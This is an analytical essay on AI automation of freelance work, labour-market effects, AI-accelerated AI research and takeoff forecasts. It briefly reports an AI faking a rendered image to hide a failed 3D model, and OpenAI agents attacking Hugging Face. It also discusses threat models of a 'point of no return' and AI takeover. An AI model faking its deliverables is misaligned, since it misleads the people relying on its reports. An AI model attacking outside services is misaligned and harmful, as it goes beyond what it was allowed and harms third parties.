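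None of these models implies that small gains will lead to large ones. AI that automates 30% of each job and never improves would produce the same productivity statistics today as AI that will automate 99% in ten years. Weak links are therefore a reason to doubt the sceptics' argument that if AI were close to doing most work, it would already be raising national productivity a great deal. But they also give sceptics a reason to expect growth to stay ordinary for some time after AI becomes very capable, because the tasks people still do will hold growth back. To tell whether large gains are near, forecasters need to know how much work AI can finish without any human step, which average productivity gains don't show.

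## Are AI systems moving from assisting workers to replacing them?

AI systems now complete some paid projects with no human help. The share they complete has risen quickly, but in the broadest tests they still fail more often than they succeed. The best evidence comes from tests in which an AI attempts a whole piece of work alone, and from payroll records, which would show job losses if AI were replacing people.

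### Freelance projects from start to finish

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on work that people had already done for money. Most of the researchers were from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The final set had 240 projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

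The AI receives the client's brief and files, works alone and hands in a result. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six systems, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were mostly small, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Many failures were basic. About 36% of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mainly in audio, images, written reports and simple code.

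The graders agreed with each other 94% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two graders who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

Scores have since risen sharply:

| Results published | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
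| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% in the same comparison. The newest score is about twice the next-highest scores listed, and it comes from the company that sells the model. With only 240 projects, that score could be about six points too high or too low by chance.

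Part of the improvement comes from changes to the test rather than better models. In 2025 each system could spend up to $30 on a project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its work until the work improved. These changes make the test more realistic but the two years harder to compare. The automation rate also ignores cost. An AI that spends the full $150 on a $200 project saves the client only a quarter of the price.

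Scores also depend on whether a person or an AI does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human graders on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, when human graders had scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it had failed to model properly. A grader had to open the 3D file to catch the fake, and an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. This supports the view that people will need to keep checking AI's work for some time.

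### Why scores on GDPval are so much higher

In the same month that Manus scored 2.5%, OpenAI researchers reported in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". Their test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

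Both results can be right, because the tests cover different kinds of work. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval mostly contains work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which language models do well. Freelance clients buy far more design, video and audio work, which the models do less well.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are also larger than GDPval's tasks, and one bad part can make a whole project fail. One client supplied a scanned plan and photographs and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. If an AI had an independent 70% chance of getting each part right, it would get all three right only 34% of the time. GDPval grades a single deliverable, so its score would be closer to 70%.

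Other tests show the same difference between doing most of a task and finishing it. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the leading model earned an average score of 77.4% but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems regular work from their own research institute, such as graphic design and project planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A colleague who did that would be useful, but someone else would have to finish the work.

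Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and made sure each brief contained enough information to complete the project. So their test doesn't measure whether AI can learn a job by doing it, which is the ability Patel thinks it lacks.

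### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Cunningham called this probably the best concrete measure of what AI can do.

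In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers used in METR's first trial, and at about five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so these results don't show how long the newest models' horizons are.

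Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, because raising the odds from even to four to one means halving the task's length twice. On the same assumption, the model could do tasks of about 50 minutes with 95% reliability and about ten minutes with 99%.

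The same problem arises when a job consists of many steps. If every step has to work and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the chance of success at one step multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
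| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The best model measured by the analyst firm Signal65 completed 98.6% of single tasks for IT professionals. At that rate, it should complete five in a row about 93% of the time. The firm put the figure at about 90% after counting the extra steps of looking up information.

Multiplying the success rates of each step understates an AI agent's chance of finishing a task if the agent can find and fix its own mistakes. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step has a 35% chance of completing ten steps. If it catches and fixes two-thirds of its mistakes, its reliability rises to about 97% a step and its chance of completing all ten rises to 71%. This may be why adding an AI critic improved results on the freelance projects.

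Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, a model's success rate didn't fall as the time a human needed to complete a project rose. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. So a model with a 16-hour time horizon on software tasks can't necessarily do two days of other office work.

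### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

If AI were replacing workers, the effect should appear in employment data before productivity data. An employer can stop hiring for a job that software now does, and payroll companies record the change within weeks.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

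The 19% is a gap between two groups, so employment in the exposed group may have fallen by a different amount. If both groups started at 100 and the number of young people in less exposed jobs grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group at 89, a fall of 11%. A gap of this size could also exist with little change in national employment. If a tenth of workers are aged 22 to 25 and a third of those have exposed jobs, the missing jobs would be about 0.6% of all employment, and some of the young people affected would have found other work.

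Remote work is one alternative explanation. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and employers may prefer experienced staff for them because beginners are hard to train at a distance. In the previous version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that the result held after they removed technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. This check is useful, but presumably few highly exposed jobs remain once the remote ones are removed.

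The business cycle is a harder objection to answer. Interest rates rose quickly from March 2022, and new entrants suffer most when firms stop hiring. Stanford's SIEPR reports that other researchers found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, so AI chatbots can't have caused a decline that started much earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with a method that removes shocks affecting a whole firm, in effect comparing exposed and less exposed jobs at the same employer. This rules out a general slump at the firm as the cause, but firms may still have hired too many junior programmers in particular.

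Two facts support AI as part of the explanation. The gap has kept widening since August 2025, long after the shock of rising interest rates, and in the 2025 data it was concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks for people instead of helping them. A general slowdown in hiring could still account for some of the gap. In Denmark, chatbot use had no visible effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024, but that evidence is too early to settle the matter.

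Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Those cuts amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs, and a company may prefer to blame AI than to admit to weak sales. In freelance work, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, a conclusion that benefits both companies.

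### How AI rewrote Bun

Developers use Bun to run JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and moved it to Rust in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting.

The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Sumner promised an article about the rewrite on 9 May and published it on 8 July, and that the rewrite itself took significantly less time than those two months. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

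People still made the decisions around the coding. Sumner chose to change languages because he was tired of worrying about crashes. He also organised the agents' work, with trial runs before the full job and a review stage in which AI looked for faults in the code. Willison calls the setup extremely sophisticated, so a less skilled engineer might have got much less from the same model.

A rewrite also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Developers have no such guide when they choose what a new product should do and find out whether customers want it. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was unimpressed by the rewrite. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) describes Sumner as someone who had long moved fast and produced mediocre engineering. Kelley has an obvious stake in the matter, but hidden flaws would take longer than two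 months to appear.

In a later example, the AI had no old program to copy. Anthropic says that one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and that more than 1,000 agents worked on it for eight days (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). The system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and file storage, but it is a prototype and nobody depends on it yet.

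### How close are they to replacing people?

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of how much such systems could save. Imagine a client who gives every project to AI first, checks the result and hires a person whenever the AI fails. The graders took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a submission, less than 2% of the time a typical project takes. If checking is that quick, all projects are the same size and the AI costs nothing, then each hour of human work yields this much more:

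| Automation rate | Gain if checking takes 11.4 minutes | Gain if checking takes two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | –13% |
| 15.8% | 16% | –2% |
| 41.3% | 66% | 31% |

The two-hour column is probably more realistic for many clients, because they don't have a finished professional version to compare with the AI's work, as the graders did. On that assumption, trying AI on every project would have wasted time until the second half of 2026. A client who knew which projects suited AI could have gained earlier by using it only on those.

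The best systems therefore seem to have just reached the point where it is worth handing them whole digital projects that are clearly specified and can be judged on delivery. Output per worker would rise several-fold if people did only a small share of the work, but the systems have not reached that point. People would still do nearly three-fifths of the projects in this index, and most jobs also involve conversations, teamwork and unwritten knowledge, which the index leaves out.

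It is hard to predict how quickly the rest will follow. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps. Yet the best score on whole freelance projects rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. Steady progress on tasks can produce rapid progress on projects if each project is a chain of steps that must all succeed. For example, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing ten steps from 35% to 60%.

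That trend will have to slow, since a score can't pass 100%, and it may slow soon if the remaining projects are the hardest. But the low scores of 2025 are no longer a good reason to think AI is far from doing complete pieces of office work. The stronger reason for doubt is that no test yet shows an AI holding a job for months, learning what its employer wants and being trusted with less and less supervision.

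## Could AI research be automated before the wider economy gains?

AI companies may be the employers best placed to automate their own work. Most employers have to buy an AI system from someone else and fit it to their work. An AI lab owns the system, understands it better than its customers do, and can give it to its researchers months before selling it. If the system helped those researchers build better models faster, and the better models sped up research again, AI could become far more capable while productivity in the rest of the economy barely changed.

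The early stages of automating AI research would hardly show up in national statistics. Suppose the leading labs together employ 10,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year. Their total cost would be $10 billion a year, or about 0.03% of US GDP. Statisticians also value most in-house research at what it costs, so a lab that made twice as many discoveries on the same budget would add nothing more to GDP. The gains would appear only after the lab had sold the better models and its customers had learned to use them.

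### When would progress keep accelerating?

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in several ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds that this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power (compute) stopped growing.

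Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, automated researchers could still make slower and slower progress.

The central variable in the model is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less compute to train a model to a given level. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency and training compute together determine a model's capability. Capability then helps produce further improvements in efficiency, alongside human researchers. This creates two feedback loops. Efficiency affects how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also raises capability, which speeds up the search. Progress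 accelerates by itself if

*s* + (*c* × *r*) > 1

Each letter is the percentage response to a 1% increase:

- *s* is how much faster improvements arrive when efficiency is higher, leaving aside any help from AI.
- *c* is how much capability rises with efficiency.
- *r* is how much faster improvements arrive when AI is more capable.

The threshold is one because growth is measured relative to the current level. If efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a year, it is growing 10% a year. Once it reaches 200, it has to rise by more than 20 a year for growth to speed up.

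In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that *s* is well below one, so AI's help has to make up the difference for progress to accelerate. If *s* is 0.4, *c* is 2 and *r* is 0.2, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *r* rises to 0.35, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These invented numbers illustrate how acceleration could begin without a sudden breakthrough.

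### Human judgement and compute as bottlenecks

The value of *r* could also fall. AI may be good at running experiments but poor at deciding which ones are worth running, an ability researchers call taste. People's judgement would then limit the pace of research.

Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI proposed ten times as many ideas but the lab could test no more of them, the extra ideas would help only if the AI could pick better ones to test. Economists have tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, but their results are inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so progress could stall if training compute stopped growing.

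AI will probably help with some parts of model building more than others, which could speed up growth temporarily. Suppose a model's training cost is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. Total cost falls by almost half, but AI can't reduce it much further until it can improve the other process. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double its speed.

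### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to estimate roughly how much AI must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. In past data, doubling either algorithmic efficiency or training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of research effort has produced one doubling of efficiency. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research productivity, which is about 15% per point.

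Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025 was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rose by about 9% for each point. They think the engineers overestimated their gain, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback loops are getting stronger.

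This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates differ widely. Keeping their other assumptions, the same formula gives these thresholds for four estimates that they cite:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

A gain of 9% a point would be enough at ten times a year. However, a rise in engineers' productivity doesn't raise research output by the same amount, because research also needs chips. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing earlier models. If researchers' work counts for a third of research effort, the fourfold gain amounts to only about 3% a point, which is below every threshold in the table. So the negative answer looks sound for the period up to mid-2026, but it rests on an average over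 more than a year, and the newest models could be well above that average.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI's contribution to research into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. In this model, if compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed, research accelerates indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

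A lab that halves the compute needed to run a model can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so better efficiency acts like population growth among automated researchers. But if capability doesn't improve too, the extra copies can only do the same tasks, and people still have to do the others. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of task, but without better efficiency the lab has to spread the same chips across all of them.

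Using METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people had to do 50% of all research tasks, one doubling would leave them with 20%, and two would leave them with 8%. This assumes that real research tasks vary in length as METR's do, and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon.

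On these assumptions, capability has been growing more than three times as fast as the condition requires. Efficiency only narrowly meets its requirement, since each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient and it needs to more than double. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. That figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on which published estimates go into the simulations. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

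The model leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion even when the simulations produce one. It also leaves out the possibility that AI develops better research taste than any person, which could cause an explosion in cases where the simulations show none. Both papers point to the same missing number, the rate at which developers are learning to get the same performance from less compute. The labs know this rate best but publish little about it.

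### What OpenAI reports

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes entirely from the company's own measurements. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

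These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and running time is weak evidence of how useful the results are. OpenAI also reports that researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but it had much more compute by then. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

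People set the priorities, and agents did a growing share of the work that followed. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' concern that human judgement could be a bottleneck.

### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks it counted.

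The pace of progress is more informative than the share of tasks automated, because a lab can automate a quarter of its tasks without progressing a quarter faster. Anthropic reaches a threshold in its safety policy if AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August the company said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the pace had risen 1.97-fold.

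METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on its version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

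METR's estimate is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but it has serious gaps. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

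AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures of capability had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers invented that method without much help from AI. Reasoning models already existed by October 2025, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration after that date, but another new method could.

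Anthropic changed its position in November. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. In a filing the next day, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. So Anthropic no longer denies that its pace of progress is doubling, but it hasn't said that its current models are enough to double it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further and finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

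### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Those using its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that gain.

If AI sped up some of the work twelvefold and left the rest alone, it would have to cover about half of the work to make the whole process 1.9 times as fast. This could plausibly describe a lab where AI writes most of the code but people still choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. Employees may also be overestimating the speedup, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

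The self-reports are still relevant to whether the model's threshold has been met. The threshold of 15% per index point is equivalent to productivity doubling about every five points. If the newest internal model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, and research output actually doubled from one to the other, the gain would exceed the threshold. But if chips are a bottleneck, doubling employees' productivity would raise research output by much less. Anthropic also hasn't published the new model's score.

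### The case that broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this picture puts too much weight on research. They argue that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and that research depends on much more than thinking. On this view, AI that could fully replace researchers would need so many general abilities that it could already do many other jobs, and the effects of automating those jobs would show up first.

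Part of this argument is that a company looking for revenue has far more to gain from automating the work of accountants and claims handlers than that of lab researchers. Lab researchers earn a tiny fraction of the roughly $20 trillion a year that Erdil estimates for remote work worldwide. The other part is that research needs experiments, chips and real-world data, and AI that thinks faster doesn't produce more of these by itself. Cunningham and colleagues list similar doubts, and add that much algorithmic progress may be progress in data and that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger research budgets.

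One weakness in the argument about money is how it values research automation. A lab that automates its researchers saves little in wages, but it may gain a lot from having next year's model a year early. That gives it a strong reason to automate research first, even though the market for research labour is small. OpenAI has said that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so at least one company has chosen to automate research first.

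The argument about inputs is stronger. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. A year is also a short period, because a lab can ease a chip shortage for a while by running its experiments more efficiently. That would tell us little about what happens once the easy savings are used up.

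Erdil and Barnett could also be right about the economy but wrong about AI labs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Self-improvement requires only the narrow kind. AI can practise on algorithms because a computer can check at once whether a change made training cheaper, but there is no such quick check of whether a manager handled a difficult employee well. AI could therefore improve very fast at programming, mathematics and model training while remaining mediocre at most jobs.

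A fast rise in capability would become transformative AI only if the narrow gains spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this might happen if an AI that was optimising algorithms found a way for models to learn from very few examples and update themselves while in use. That is close to the on-the-job learning that Patel thinks today's systems lack. Nobody has shown that an AI that is good at benchmarks could make such a discovery, and this is probably the weakest step in the research-first argument.

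Governments and the public could also interrupt the process. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The labs may stop themselves. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the company admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

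### Which productivity figures would reveal it?

If AI research is automated first, GDP and national productivity give almost no early warning. Anthropic may have doubled its pace of improvement in the past year, and American output per hour would look the same either way. Flat productivity in the first few years is therefore only weak evidence that research isn't being automated first. But on Erdil and Barnett's view, capability and output should rise together, so flat productivity would be stronger evidence against rapid AI progress.

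The labs' productivity matters most here, and some measures of it are much better than others. Labs can produce far more code or run far more agents without making faster progress, as the gap between programmers' commits and releases showed. Tadepalli's results suggest that the best single measure would be how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling. Cunningham and colleagues also want labs to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

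Public models are a poor substitute for this data. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The companies therefore control the most informative evidence, and they have incentives both to overstate and to understate their progress. A firm about to sell shares benefits from reporting fast progress, while one that has promised extra precautions if the pace doubles has a reason to report slightly less than a doubling.

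Revenue and tests of whole jobs can show whether the gains are spreading. Suppose a lab's models improved twice as fast on benchmarks for two years, while customers' spending and scores on freelance projects rose no faster than before. That would suggest a narrow acceleration, which could continue for some time without transforming the economy. If scores on unfamiliar office work began to rise faster soon after research sped up, the gains would be broadening, though they might take years to appear in national productivity.

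## What did short-timeline forecasts say we would see by now?

People who expect transformative AI soon disagree about what the economy will look like just before it arrives. Some expect growth to speed up visibly first, so for them ordinary growth in 2026 counts against an early date. Others expect ordinary growth until very late, so they learn almost nothing from today's productivity figures. Forecasters in both groups wrote down their expectations years ago.

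### Christiano: growth speeds up in stages

This debate is mostly about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts quotes a fuller version, which adds that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of 9% a year, and doubling in four takes 19%. The world economy usually grows about 3% a year.

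Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. In a passage discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, an investor could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on a less powerful AI that would still transform the world.

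A slow takeoff can still be fast by ordinary standards. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. Here is that case with human output fixed at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 100.4 | – |
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
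| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and ordinary growth in human output would make it more than double. This meets Christiano's condition, even though AI adds only about 1% to what people produce at the start of those four years.

The example also shows which dates the statistics can rule out. If the 100% year were 2029, AI would be adding about 7 percentage points to growth in 2026, which isn't happening. If it were 2030, AI would be adding 2.4 points, which is very hard to reconcile with American productivity growth of about 2%. If it were 2031, AI would be adding 0.8 points, which the national figures can't exclude. So on a smooth path, flat statistics rule out a transformation within three or four years, but it could still come in five. The real economy has weak links, so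 growth would probably build up more slowly than in the example, and the earliest possible dates would be later.

### Kokotajlo: the decisive events may come first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against using economic growth as a signal of when transformative AI will arrive. He had heard people say that transformative AI must be more than five years away because otherwise it would already be boosting growth. Sceptics make nearly the same argument today. He had also heard that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025. Growth did not reach 8%, so people who accept that reasoning should now doubt the 2032 date.

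Kokotajlo rejects this reasoning. He thinks the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both economic growth and the point of no return, but the two might depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once those abilities exist. Anyone who expects them to arrive together would need to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

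He sketches several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- **Cost.** AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace millions of workers. A single system that advised a political faction could cost $1 million a day to run and still be worth it.
- **Speed.** Faster growth requires new products, factories and robots, and new firms have to displace established ones. A political or military takeover might take less time, as wars often do.
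- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, so that it never raised output.
- **Successive inventions.** Research might move so fast that, by the time one generation of AI had spread through the economy, a much more dangerous one already existed.

His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He says these arguments are not conclusive and that growth could still come first.

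In a reply, Matthew Barnett agreed with Kokotajlo on this point, quoting a textbook passage that says major technologies can lower output at first because firms have to restructure. He and Erdil later argued that broad automation would come before research automation. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so that AI could speed up the economy months or years before substantially better versions existed.

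The evidence since then on Christiano's reply is mixed. Programmers adopted AI tools very quickly. But large companies take two to 18 months to buy a system, according to the NANDA interviews, and Anthropic has been releasing better models every few months. So the next generation often arrives before large companies are using the last one.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population had been growing about 0.14% a year, which doubles a population in 500 years. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but common estimates are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that he now thought the Industrial Revolution gave less support to a gap between growth and the point of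 no return. The exchange weakened his best precedent but did not affect his argument about cost and speed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, goes further than Kokotajlo. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he expects world GDP "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He thinks regulation already limits growth more than technology does. He notes that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little. He also doubts that slightly worse AI would be nearly as valuable, since chimpanzees have most of the human brain's biological machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies do select AI for it.

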